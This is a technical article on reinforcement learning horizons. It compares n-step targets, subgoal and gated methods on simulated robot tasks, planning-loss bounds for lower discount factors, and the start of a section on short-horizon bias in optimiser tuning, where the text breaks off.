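When V is zero everywhere, λ acts like a second discount factor, and a low λ or a low γ wrongly favours the quick policy. With an exact V, a low λ does no harm, because the first TD error after a quick action already includes the delayed penalty. But if γ is 0.5, the penalty still counts for only 20 × 0.5⁵, or 0.625 points, however accurate V is.

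More data reduces noise but may not fix wrong estimates. Further training or a more accurate network can help with those. If the error comes from following a worse policy's actions, however, more records from that policy will only reproduce it, and the learner needs newer data, an off-policy correction or a smaller n. Neither more data nor better estimates will correct a wrong objective.

Training a policy to maximize discounted reward can improve its undiscounted total. In a simulated pole-balancing task with up to 1,000 steps per attempt, Schulman and colleagues got their best results with a discount factor γ between 0.96 and 0.99, although they scored the policies without discounting. Discounting reduces variance, and it adds little bias if an action's effects fade within about 1/(1 − γ) steps, but a lot if the largest effect comes last.

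## What happened when long robot tasks were trained with shorter horizons?

Long robot tasks expose both weaknesses of value targets. Small errors in one-step targets can build up over the thousands of steps a task may last, while longer targets copy the behaviour in the recordings, which is often mediocre. Several research groups have used simulated robots to test ways of shortening the chain of estimates.

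### A billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues asked whether more data alone would let standard methods learn long tasks. They chose four hard tasks from OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robots. In one, a robot arm moves eight cubes to given positions. In two others, the arm solves a 20-button or 24-button version of Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze.

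Scripted controllers produced up to a billion recorded steps for each task, about 1,000 times the usual amount. They moved random cubes, pressed random buttons or walked to random places, without any information about the test goals. The learning program had to learn from these recordings how to reach a given goal, and it was rewarded only for reaching it. To keep other difficulties out of the experiment, the researchers gave the program exact positions instead of camera images and removed test goals that required behaviour unlike anything in the recordings.

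None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and none succeeded with the eight cubes. One of them, SAC+BC, uses one-step targets and keeps its policy close to the recorded actions. On the 20-button puzzle, it succeeded in 17% of attempts after training on a million steps and 16% after a billion.

Making the neural networks up to 35 times larger helped on some tasks but did not remove the plateau. The largest had 591 million parameters and took eight days to train. Different network designs, learning rates, batch sizes and longer training did not remove the plateau either. The standard methods generally did improve with more data from the same scripts when the task had only two cubes or 16 buttons, so the recordings were probably good enough. But this comparison can't show that task length caused the plateau, because a task with eight cubes is longer than one with two and also has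 far more possible arrangements.

To isolate the effect of length, Park and colleagues used a simpler task, the combination lock, which Xu and colleagues later adapted. The lock is a chain of states where a wrong action sends the learner back to the start. Park and colleagues trained DQN with one-step and 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. In the longest lock, information about the goal passes through about 4,000 estimates with one-step targets but only about 64 with 64-step targets.

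The success rate fell faster with one-step targets as the lock grew. The two versions had similar training errors, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values and became less accurate with distance from the goal. Larger networks and slower updates gave little or no improvement.

The data in this test suited long targets because each 64-step recording contained either only right actions or only wrong ones, so the target for a right action never included a later mistake. The target for a wrong action included 63 more wrong ones, which made that action look 63 points worse than it was. This error was harmless because it made the right action look better by comparison.

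### Longer targets and subgoals

On the robot tasks, Park and colleagues first changed only the value target in SAC+BC, replacing one-step targets with 50-step targets for the cubes and the maze and 25-step targets for the puzzles.

They also built SHARSA, which shortens both the value horizon and the policy horizon by making decisions at two levels. The upper level proposes 32 subgoals that resemble states that appear 25 or 50 steps later in the recordings. A value function trained on n-step returns scores each subgoal by how well it helps reach the final goal, and the program picks the best one. The lower level imitates recorded actions that led to similar subgoals. In double SHARSA, the lower level also generates several actions and picks the one with the highest estimated value for reaching the subgoal.

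The table shows the percentage of successful attempts after training on 100 million recorded steps. "Imitation with subgoals" has the same two levels as SHARSA but no value function.

| Task | SAC+BC, one-step | SAC+BC, n-step | Imitation with subgoals | SHARSA | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 26 | 36 | 22 |
| 20-button puzzle | 19 | 71 | 6 | 96 | 94 |
| 24-button puzzle | 14 | 21 | 4 | 64 | 72 |
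| Humanoid maze | 36 | 91 | 27 | 53 | 68 |

Longer targets made the largest difference in the maze and the 20-button puzzle. They made no difference with the cubes, where only the methods with subgoals had any success. SHARSA led on the cubes with less data, but with a billion steps of data its success rate fell to 21%, below the 27% for imitation with subgoals, which learns no values. Shortening the horizon clearly helped overall, but the kind that helped depended on the task.

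Shortening the horizon also required a lot of data. With only a million recorded steps, n-step SAC+BC and both versions of SHARSA scored about zero on the puzzles, below one-step SAC+BC. These scores may overstate the problem, because the researchers had tuned each method's settings on the billion-step recordings.

Park and colleagues caution that SHARSA and other methods based on n-step returns assume that recorded behaviour is close to optimal within each short segment, although double SHARSA relaxes this somewhat. Their training procedure probably made the assumption easier to satisfy. For half of the value training, the goal was a state that the same recording reached later, so the recorded actions led there, though not always by the shortest route. If there were one fixed goal and the robot wandered at random, most recorded actions would lead somewhere else.

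### A gate for recorded actions

Xu and colleagues designed Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL) for recordings that mix good and bad actions. Their error law implies that no single n suits such data, so HQL determines at each recorded action whether to extend the target through it.

For each update, the program takes stretches of 16 consecutive recorded steps and does the following:

1. At each state, it generates four candidate actions with a model that imitates the recorded behaviour.
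2. It estimates the values of the recorded action and the four candidates.
3. If the recorded action scores at least as high as the best candidate, its gate opens. Otherwise the gate stays closed.
4. Working backwards from the end of the stretch, it calculates a target for every step.

Let c(t + 1) be 1 if the gate at the next step is open and 0 if it is closed. Without discounting, the target is

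target(t) = r(t) + V(s(t + 1)) + c(t + 1) × [target(t + 1) − Q(t + 1)]

where Q(t + 1) is the current estimate for the next recorded action. The first two terms are the ordinary one-step target. The bracket is the difference between what the later part of the recording indicates and what the learner currently estimates.

Suppose each step loses 1 point and the learner values the next state at −10. If the next recorded action also has an estimated value of −10 and no candidate scores higher, the gate opens. If that action's target is −8, the learner adds the 2-point improvement to the current step's target, which becomes −1 − 10 + 2 = −9. If the recorded action's estimated value is −15 instead, the gate closes and the target is the one-step value, −1 − 10 = −11.

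The gate serves the same purpose as importance sampling but doesn't need the probability of each recorded action, which is hard to get from many modern robot policies. Xu and colleagues derive it from a policy that reweights recorded behaviour towards actions with higher estimated values. The recorded behaviour's probabilities then cancel out of the importance weight. As the preference for higher values becomes absolute, the weight becomes a yes-or-no comparison. The researchers also tried gates that open partway. In one run on each of 30 tasks, the average success rate was 36% with every gate fully open, 57% with the best partial gate and 61% with the yes-or-no gate.

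The main weakness is that the gate relies on the learner's own estimates. If the estimates rank a bad action above the alternatives, the target will follow it.

In the combination-lock test, one wrong action in 500 ruined the 64-step estimates, even though 88% of the 64-step recordings contained no mistake after the first action. Xu and colleagues also tried higher error rates, up to one at which only 25% of the recordings were free of such mistakes. HQL's estimates stayed more accurate than those from one-step and 64-step targets at every length of lock. These results suggest that Park and colleagues' caveat about assuming near-optimal segments matters a great deal, at least in a task where one mistake can undo thousands of steps.

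The robot results support the same conclusion. On 30 OGBench tasks, each program learned from recordings and then practised for a million steps. Afterwards, HQL averaged a 74% success rate, compared with 49% for the best ordinary method, which used eight-step targets. A version that used the same 16-step stretches with every gate open did worst. With three cubes, HQL succeeded in 54% of attempts, while both ordinary multi-step methods scored zero.

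The researchers also tested HQL on eight tasks from OCBench, a set of robot-arm tasks that last 1,000 to 5,000 steps. Every method chose 25 actions at a time, and HQL applied its gate to each group of 25. HQL averaged 82%, compared with 53% for ordinary 100-step targets and 46% for ordinary 200-step targets. The 200-step targets did worse than the 100-step targets on seven of the eight tasks, as one would expect if they included more poor actions. Each method had only one training run, so the differences on individual tasks are uncertain.

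### Why most targets remained one step long

HQL was designed to make long targets safe, but it rarely produced them. In the OGBench tests, 77% of its targets were one step long, 17% were two steps long and 6% were three to six steps long, although the stretches contained 16 steps.

The gate's design explains most of this. The candidates come from a model that imitates the recordings, so a typical recorded action is about as good as a typical candidate. If the recorded action and the four candidates are equally likely to score highest, the recorded action does so one time in five, and only then is the target extended. About 80% of targets would then stop after one step, 16% after two and 4% after three or more, which is close to the observed split. With N candidates, the chance of extending the target is 1/(N + 1), so a larger N brings HQL closer to ordinary one-step learning.

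The average target was only about 1.3 steps long. According to the error law, this should reduce the squared error from accumulated noise by about a quarter, which seems too little to explain such a large gain in success. Xu and colleagues argue that the gain depends on which targets the gate extends. That is plausible, since the version with every gate open did so badly. A gate that opened at random one time in five would test the explanation more directly.

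How HQL samples its data may also contribute. It trains on consecutive steps, while the one-step method it was compared with draws steps independently. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) found in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* that training on consecutive steps sometimes helped even with ordinary one-step targets.

The average success rate was 60% with 4 candidates, 52% with 8 and 46% with 16. This doesn't settle the question, because changing the number of candidates also changed how many actions the robot chose from when it acted.

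### Using long recordings as limits

Abraham and colleagues keep one-step targets and use long recordings to set limits on the estimates. Their method, LQL, is based on the fact that acting optimally from now on can't be worse, on average, than following the recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally.

Suppose a recorded action and the two after it lose 3 points in total and lead to a state worth −5. The first action must then be worth at least −8. If the current estimate is −12, LQL adds a penalty that pushes it up. If the recorded actions had instead lost 40 points, the limit would be −45, and an estimate of −12 would already satisfy it, so LQL would add no penalty. An n-step target would pull the estimate down towards −45. A second limit pushes down the estimate for a later state if following the recorded path to that state would seem better than acting optimally from an earlier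 one.

The upper limit addresses a serious fault in one-step learning, which can produce value estimates higher than any possible true value. In the giant humanoid maze, every reward was −1 or 0, so no true value could be positive. With one-step targets, the average estimate rose above zero in 14 of 15 training runs and grew beyond 900. With LQL, the estimates stayed within the possible range.

Policies trained with one-step targets never solved any of the maze's five tasks. Among the ordinary multi-step methods, four-step targets had the highest success rate, at 38.4%, while 64-step targets reached only 6.1%. LQL reached 75.7% with 64-step stretches.

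The poor result for 64-step targets seems to contradict the 91% that Park and colleagues achieved in the same maze with 50-step targets. The experiments differed in several ways, including the amount of data, but the most important difference may be the choice of goals. Abraham and colleagues gave each task one fixed goal. Few of the recorded walks were heading for that goal, so long targets included many steps in the wrong direction.

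LQL's limits hold only on average, but each penalty uses a single recording. If an action leads to a return of −5 or −15 with equal chance, its true value is −10. A recording that returns −5 suggests that the action is worth at least −5 and pushes the estimate up, but a recording that returns −15 doesn't push it down as much. This can make risky actions look too good. When the researchers added random noise to the robots' actions, LQL still did at least as well as one-step learning at every noise level they tried.

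### Scoring several actions together

Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, train a value function to score five consecutive actions as one decision. The target is the sum of the rewards from those five steps and an estimate of the rewards that follow. An ordinary five-step target assigns this total to the first action alone, so that action's estimated value is biased if the other four recorded actions were poor choices. Action chunking avoids this bias by assigning the total to all five actions together.

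Across 25 OGBench tasks, chunking reached an average success rate of 86% after practice. The same method without chunks reached 63% with one-step targets and 50% with n-step targets. Better value estimates may explain only part of the gain. The chunked policy also moved more smoothly and paused less, so it explored more of its surroundings.

A chunk can't be very long, because the robot carries it out without reacting to what happens. In tests with three cubes, chunks of 10 actions worked best, chunks of 25 ended with a lower success rate, and chunks of 50 never succeeded.

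*Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) identifies a remaining bias in the targets that Li and colleagues describe as unbiased. It arises because the recorded robot could react between actions, but a robot following a fixed chunk can't. Suppose the recorded robot turned left only when an object had slipped to the left. The sequence "reach, then turn left" would look reliable in the recordings, but it would often fail if the robot committed to it before knowing which way the object would slip. The bias disappears if each action always has the same result.

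Xu and colleagues compared HQL, LQL and chunking on the same 30 OGBench tasks, giving each method the same number of value targets per update. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts at the end of practice.

| Method | Three cubes | Giant humanoid maze | Average, all 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 26 | 0 | 45 |
| LQL | 35 | 26 | 62 |
| HQL | 54 | 28 | 74 |
| HQL with chunks | 84 | 29 | 81 |

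Chunking did badly in the maze partly because the humanoid needs 21 numbers for each action. A chunk of eight actions therefore needs 168, and choosing the best of a few random proposals covers very little of that range. LQL scored 26% in the giant maze, far below the 75.7% its designers reported with longer stretches of data. The ranking therefore applies to this budget and may not hold in general.

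### Preferring reliable actions

*Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (Kang and Kwon, 2026) deals with mixed recordings by favouring actions that lead to consistent results. An action may have a high average return only because a few recordings went well afterwards, and n-step returns worsen this problem because they include more of what happened after the action.

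The VAN-Flow method estimates how likely each possible return is, instead of only the average, and gives more weight to the lower returns. In a simplified version of the formula, an action that earns 100 or 0 with equal chance might count as 25 instead of 50, while an action that always earns 50 would still count as 50. VAN-Flow generates several candidate actions and picks the one with the highest adjusted score. On more than 40 tasks, it consistently did better than the methods the researchers compared it with. The gains were largest in long tasks and those with highly variable returns.

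This approach changes the objective. Suppose one action earns 200 or 0 with equal chance and another always earns 60. The first averages 100, but its adjusted score is 50, so the program chooses the second. That may be sensible when most of the variation comes from inconsistent behaviour in the recordings, but it can lower the true return when the variation comes from the task itself.

### What the robot tasks leave untested

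None of these experiments tests the failure in Nidadala and Guthi's counterexample, where an early gain leads to a larger penalty beyond the horizon. The methods that learn values estimate later rewards instead of setting them to zero, and the tasks reward reaching a goal and have no hidden late penalty. The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the counterexample, and Park and colleagues' case for shorter horizons is compatible with Nidadala and Guthi's warning against them.

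Even a learner that ignored later rewards would fail differently here than in the counterexample. In a maze where each step loses 1 point, every policy scores −50 over the first 50 steps unless it can reach the goal by then. The learner would therefore have no reason to prefer any direction, whereas in the counterexample it prefers the wrong action.

The lower level of SHARSA comes closest to the risk. Its only objective is to reach the next subgoal, which in the cube task describes where the cubes should be. If the robot could damage a cube on the way, two routes to the same subgoal might have very different consequences later, and the lower level's objective would not favor the safer one. The upper level could learn that some subgoals tend to lead to damage, but it doesn't choose the route.

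A small change to the cube task would test the counterexample directly. Suppose the task lasts 1,000 steps and the robot earns 10 points for each of eight cubes it puts in position. It can drop a cube into place in 25 steps or set it down carefully in 50. Dropping a cube cracks it, and the robot loses 200 points if any cube is cracked at the end.

| Policy | First 50 rewards | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
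| Drop every cube | 20 | −120 |
| Set every cube down carefully | 10 | 80 |

The state would have to include which cubes are cracked, since otherwise a failure might come from missing information. The recordings would need to include both kinds of behaviour and continue to the final penalty. Researchers could then train three learners on the same data: one that counts only 50 rewards, one that adds an estimate of later rewards to those 50, and one that uses full returns. They would need to measure both the 50-step score and the true return, because success at placing the cubes would not reveal the damage.

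Two other versions of the task would test this explanation. In one, the penalty would arrive 20 steps after the first drop, well within the window. In the other, the robot could repair a cracked cube before the end with little loss of reward. If the counterexample describes the problem correctly, a learner that re-plans over 50 rewards should do well in both versions but keep dropping cubes in the original, however much data it has. The learner that estimates later rewards should start placing cubes carefully once its estimates for early steps reflect the penalty. If it still dropped cubes after long training on good recordings, its estimates would be at fault, and a longer window might not be the best remedy.

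## Why can planning for less than the true horizon give a better policy?

Planning with a lower discount factor than the task prescribes can give a better policy, even when the policy is evaluated with the task's own factor. This changes the objective, whereas the learners in the robot experiments kept the true objective and shortened only the chain of estimates. A planner rarely knows the task exactly, so it usually works from a *model*, meaning estimates of the reward each action brings and the state it leads to. A plan that looks further ahead relies on more of those estimates.

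### How a plan exploits errors in its model

Suppose an agent can take 3 points now or follow one of 20 routes, each of which gives either 10 points or nothing ten steps later. Each route succeeds 10% of the time, so it is worth 1 point on average, and the task has no discounting. The agent has tried each route five times. If a route succeeded twice, the agent estimates that it is worth 4 points. Any one route has an 8% chance of looking at least that good, but there is an 82% chance that at least one of the 20 will. When that happens, the planner picks the best-looking route and gives up 3 points for an average of 1.

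If the planner discounts by 0.9 per step, the prize counts for 3.49 points, and a route must succeed in all five trials to beat the 3 points on offer. The chance that any of the 20 routes does this is about 1 in 5,000. But the planner would also usually turn down a route that really succeeded 80% of the time and was worth 8 points. With 50 trials of each route, the planner wouldn't need the discount, because planning without one would lead to the wrong choice less than one time in 500.

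*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) calls this error planner overfitting. In machine learning, a program overfits when it has so much freedom that it fits chance patterns in its data, and the usual remedy is to restrict its choices.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that lowering the discount factor, γ, restricts which policies planning can choose. They fix the states, actions and rewards of a task, and count the policies that would be best under at least one possible set of transition probabilities. When γ is 0, the only such policy, barring ties, is to take the highest immediate reward in each state. Raising γ adds policies to the set and never removes any. With S states and A actions, the set eventually contains at least A^(S−2) policies,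 unless the highest reward is available in every state. For 10 states and 2 actions, it grows from 1 policy to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible ones.

### The planning-loss bound

Jiang and colleagues define the *planning loss* as the return of the best policy minus the return of the planner's policy, from whichever starting state makes the difference largest. They measure both returns in the real task, with its own discount factor, γ_task. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R, that the planner knows them, and that it has seen the result of each action m times in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss is at most

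R × [1/(1 − γ_task) − 1/(1 − γ)] + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √(log(2SAK/δ)/(2m))

where γ is the planner's discount factor and K is the number of policies in the set described above.

The first term is the most the planner can lose by giving later rewards too little weight. It grows as γ falls, is zero when γ equals γ_task, and does not depend on the data.

The second term bounds the loss from errors in the model. The square root bounds the error in an average of m samples, so it shrinks as m grows. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because the estimated future value can be as large as R/(1 − γ), and the other because errors recur at every step of the plan. The factor of 2 appears because the planner can both underestimate the best policy and overestimate the one it chooses.

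The table gives the discount factor that minimises the bound for 10 states, 2 actions, R = 1, γ_task = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. For simplicity, K is 1,024 throughout.

| Samples of each action in each state | Best γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.678 | 3.1 | 98.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.898 | 9.8 | 95.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.968 | 31.1 | 84.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.990 | 98.3 | 50.8 |

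The best effective horizon grows with the square root of m, so ten times as much data makes it about three times as long. The limits are nearly useless in this task, where no policy can lose more than 100 points. Even a million samples of every action guarantee only that the planner loses no more than 50.

The number of policies also matters less than the overfitting argument implies. Increasing it from 1 to 1,024 raises the second term by less than half, whereas increasing γ from 0 to 0.99 multiplies 1/(1 − γ)² by 10,000. In a task this small, the bound favours short horizons mainly because errors build up over a long plan. The number of policies matters more when there are many states.

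### Horizons that lengthen with more data

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 randomly generated tasks, each with 10 states, 2 actions and a γ_task of 0.99. In each state, an action could lead to any of five next states. For each task, they produced 1,000 sets of records with 5 attempts each, and did the same with 10, 20 and 50 attempts. Each attempt consisted of ten random actions. They built a model from each set, planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and measured how well each resulting policy did in the real task.

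The loss was typically U-shaped and lowest at an intermediate γ. On average the best γ rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. The best γ correlated positively with the amount of data in almost every task. This supports the bound's prediction that the best γ rises with more data, but not the values it gives. Even the largest datasets had only about 25 samples per action in each state, and for that amount of data the bound gives a best γ of 0.

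Short plans work well in random tasks of this kind because the agent could be almost anywhere after two or three steps, so an early choice has little effect on later rewards. The tasks also contain nothing like a late penalty. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) studies which features of a task limit the loss from a short plan when the model is accurate.

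The same pattern appeared with a strict cutoff on planning depth. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, a planner that simulates many possible futures from the current state, on a task that usually lasts hundreds of steps. The simulator was accurate, but a limited number of simulations gave only a rough picture of the future. An intermediate depth always scored highest, and the best depth increased as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

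*HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar effect with a learned model. Its planner looked ahead six steps by default. When only that number changed, the best results on all four tasks came at 6 to 14 steps. At 20 steps, scores on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at six.

A planner can avoid overfitting without discounting the future more heavily. Arumugam and colleagues had the planner assume that the agent would sometimes act at random, which led it to favor plans that depend less on exact details of the model. On the same kind of random tasks, an intermediate amount of randomness worked best, much as an intermediate discount factor had. The best amount of randomness fell as the model improved, whereas the best discount factor had risen.

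The two methods can lead to different choices when a penalty comes late. In the five-decision task, a single quick action brings a penalty of 20 points at the end. A planner with γ below 0.665 still chooses the quick action, but a planner that keeps γ at 1 and assumes some actions will be random chooses the patient one, unless it assumes that every action will be random.

### Lower discounting as regularisation

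*Regularisation* is the general name for restrictions that keep a learner from fitting noise. Amit and colleagues prove that lowering γ in temporal-difference learning has exactly the same effect as keeping γ_task and adding a penalty on the square of each value estimate, once the rewards and learning rate are rescaled. The weight of the penalty is

(γ_task − γ)/(2γ)

which is 0.05 when γ falls from 0.99 to 0.9. It pulls large estimates towards zero, which helps if they are large by accident.

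In small grid tasks, planning over a shorter horizon helped most when there was little data, the data covered the states fairly evenly, and the agent's position depended for a long time on where it started (slow mixing). On simulated robots trained for 200,000 steps, a discount factor γ of about 0.99 gave the best undiscounted return, and lower values generally did better with less training. L2 regularisation, which penalises large learned parameters, worked about as well as lowering γ in the grids and sometimes better on the robots.

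Even with this finding, a short horizon can be risky in a task that mixes slowly. A short recording of such a task covers few situations, which makes the estimates noisy, but an early action can also have long-lasting effects. In this test, Amit and colleagues measured how accurately the learner evaluated a fixed policy, not whether it would choose the right one.

A lower γ also leads to the same policy as a deliberately blurred model. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the planner behaves as if, at each step, there were a chance of

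(γ_task − γ)/γ_task

that the agent would land in a random state, whatever it did. Going from 0.99 to 0.9 makes this chance 1 in 11, which amounts to adding one imaginary observation for every ten real ones. An action with 10 recorded results gets one imaginary result, and an action with 10,000 gets 1,000, although its estimate needs the least correction. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, criticise the method on these grounds. In later work, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024) set the strength of the correction separately for each state and action. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from recorded behaviour and preferences, likewise lowers the discount factor only where its value estimates vary most.

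### When the estimates stay wrong

More data may not help if the learner cannot represent the true values. In *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer (2008) trained a program to play Tetris using a simple formula to estimate the value of each board. The score is the number of lines removed, so the natural discount factor γ is 1. The program removed about 4,000 lines per game with γ at 1, and slightly more than 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, which gives an effective horizon of only six to eight moves.

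The standard error bounds don't fully explain why lowering γ improves the policy. They imply that a lower γ should help whenever the approximation error is above a threshold, which is tiny if γ_task is near 1, but Petrik and Scherrer show that the bounds can overstate the true error by a factor of up to 1,000 when γ is 0.999. Their other explanation is that Tetris gives rewards only occasionally, while the value formula adds an error at every step. Lowering γ can then remove more accumulated error than useful reward.

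Rewards in Tetris are sparse only in the sense that filling a line takes at least 2.5 pieces on average. A task with a single distant reward can instead benefit from a longer horizon. In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026), all the programs did poorly on a long task in which a robot arm moved two cubes, but they all improved when the discount factor γ rose from 0.99 to 0.999.

Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, propose another reason a shorter horizon can help. They argue that a good representation can be harder to find for long horizons. A representation is the set of features that a neural network computes from the state and then uses to calculate a value. When they trained PPO on six simulated-robot tasks of up to 1,000 steps and scored it without discounting, the best discount factor for the value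 network was always below 1.

A lower γ also makes the value targets less noisy, so Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. They used the fixed-horizon method of De Asis and colleagues, which makes a separate undiscounted prediction for each horizon. When the network had to learn only the horizons up to the one the agent used, the best horizon was usually shorter than the task. When it always had to learn all horizons up to 1,024 steps, the shorter ones lost this advantage. The network's features seem to explain the difference, because in the second case they had to support predictions for long horizons even if the agent used a short one.

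They also calculated how well random features could fit the exact values in a chain of 100 states. The error was larger for higher discount factors, even though the calculation involved no sampling noise. They don't claim that a higher discount factor always makes good features harder to find.

### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Lefebvre and Durand (2025) argue in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* that planning over a short horizon loses less when some information is hidden from the agent. An agent that can't tell two states apart can't act differently in them, so it has less influence over what happens later. Their version of the planning-loss bound accounts for this influence and for how much the value of the best policy varies between states. If actions don't affect the next state, the agent loses nothing by choosing the action with the best immediate reward.

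In one experiment, 10,000 random tasks with 10 states each were generated, and the states were merged into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations. The discount factor γ above which the best policy stops changing tended to be lower when there were fewer observations. With a single observation, even γ = 0 gave that same policy.

They then trained PPO to balance a pole on a cart. With exact measurements, the highest γ they tried, 0.98, gave the best results. With moderate noise in the measurements, a lower γ sometimes did better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task.

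These results depend on the agent's actions having few lasting effects that it could have controlled. Hiding part of the state does not remove a late penalty. For example, if the agent in the five-decision task can't see whether it has taken a quick action, it can still follow the rule "always be patient", and the threshold of 0.665 still applies.

### The bound and a late penalty

The planning-loss bound assumes that no reward is negative, so applying it to the five-decision task means adding 20 points to each of the six rewards. A quick action then earns 21, a patient one 20, and the final reward is 0 or 20. Every policy gains 120 points, so the ranking stays the same. For a task of six undiscounted rewards, the first term becomes

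R × [6 − (1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵)]

With R = 21 and γ = 0.6, the first term is about 76 points. The second term is zero if the model is perfect. The planner still chooses the quick policy, whose discounted return is 0.75 before the shift, and loses 15 points. The bound therefore holds, but it allows a loss of almost four times the penalty. A larger penalty raises R, which raises the first term proportionally, and more data does not lower it.

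Unlike a strict cutoff, a discount lets a large enough penalty change the plan however late it comes. With γ at 0.6, a penalty of more than about 30 points would make the planner patient. If the penalty came 20 steps later, it would have to exceed 800,000 points to have the same effect.

*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a lower γ is equivalent to a kind of pessimism, in which the planner prepares for the worst of several possible models. That makes sense when later rewards are positive, because giving them less weight is cautious, but giving less weight to a later penalty is optimistic.

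### How to tell the two situations apart

A lower γ can raise the score on the first few steps whether the problem is model error or a late penalty, so a practitioner needs the true return over the whole task to tell the two apart. If the problem is model error, the full return should be highest at an intermediate γ, and that γ should rise as data accumulate. If it is a late penalty, the full return will drop once γ is too low to take the penalty into account, and more data won't change the γ at which this happens.

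Recorded data can provide a rough test for choosing γ without new trials. Jiang and colleagues divided their records into three parts, built a model from two of them, and planned with several values of γ. They evaluated each plan with γ_task in a model built from the remaining part, and repeated this for each part in turn. The γ with the best average result came close to the best fixed choice at every amount of data. They warn that a small test set can favour short-sighted policies, since a model built from few observations contains too little randomness.

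The test can also miss a late penalty if the records stop before it occurs. Even complete records may not include a rare penalty. If it occurs once in 1,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that 100 attempts won't include it. The practitioner therefore needs to know from other sources how late a serious penalty could occur and which early actions could cause it.

The model's accuracy over the length of the plan also matters. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), three versions of a learned model differed sevenfold in one-step prediction error. Versions with lower error planned better for near goals, but for distant goals the two with the lowest error did worse than random actions.

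Long plans can also give poor results because of the measure the planner minimises. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), success fell from 94% for goals 25 steps away to 26% for goals 100 steps away. With the same model but a learned measure of how reachable the goal was, success was 98% at both distances. A shorter horizon would have hidden the fault in the original measure. But the learned measure needed accurate predictions. With a less accurate model, its success rate was only 34%, compared with 70% for a simpler measure.

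If the data are too poor for a long plan but the task may have harmful effects that appear late, improving the model is safer than lowering γ. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) combined a few samples from a new task with knowledge of what similar tasks had in common. Giving more weight to accurate prior knowledge reduced the planning loss and lengthened the best horizon.

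## Does tuning an optimiser over a few training steps cause the same error?

Training a neural network is itself a long task, but engineers often choose its settings by how well they work over the first few hundred steps. Settings chosen this way can lower the error quickly and then hold back the rest of training. This mistake resembles the earlier ones, except that the harm is lost progress rather than a late penalty.

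### Training as a task with a horizon

A network's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and its *loss* measures how wrong its answers are. At each step, the training program uses a small batch of examples to estimate the *gradient*, which is how the loss would change with each parameter, and then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that should lower the loss. The *learning rate* sets how far they move, and the *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into moves. The simplest optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameters. Most engineers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which also adjust the size of the move for each parameter.

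*Meta-optimisation* means choosing a learning rate, or learning a whole optimiser, by its effect on the loss after some number of training steps. In reinforcement-learning terms, the learning rate at each step is the action and the fall in the loss is the reward. A meta-optimiser may need thousands of trial runs, so researchers usually stop each one after h steps, far fewer than the T steps of a full run.

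Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* that tuning an optimiser over a few training steps leads to learning rates that are much too small. They called this effect *short-horizon bias* and explained it with a model simple enough to solve exactly.

### The noisy quadratic model

In the model, the loss is a bowl with its lowest point at zero in every direction. If θ is the position in one direction, the expected loss is

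½ × sum over directions of c × (θ² + σ²)

where c is the curvature in that direction and σ² is the variance of the noise. (Wu and colleagues write h for curvature.) The bowl is steep where c is large and shallow where it is small. The noise stands for the randomness of small batches: at each step, the program sees a bowl of the right shape whose lowest point has shifted by a random amount. The σ² term is the same whatever the program does, so the losses below leave it out.

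Let q be the expected value of θ² and α the learning rate. One step of stochastic gradient descent changes q to

(1 − αc)² × q + (αcσ)²

The first term is the progress towards the lowest point, and the second is the noise that the step adds. In a steep direction, a high learning rate adds a lot of noise, so cutting the rate lowers the loss at once. In a shallow direction, progress is slow even at a high rate, and cutting the rate almost stops it.

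Suppose the loss has one steep direction with c = 1 and one shallow direction with c = 0.01, and the noise variance is 1 in both. At the start, q is 1 in the steep direction and 100 in the shallow one, so each contributes 0.5 to a total loss of 1. The *greedy* schedule always picks the learning rate that gives the lowest expected loss after the next step. Another schedule holds the rate at 1 for 200 steps and then cuts it to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

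| Steps taken | Loss, greedy schedule | Loss, high rate and then cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 300 | 0.42 | 0.013 |

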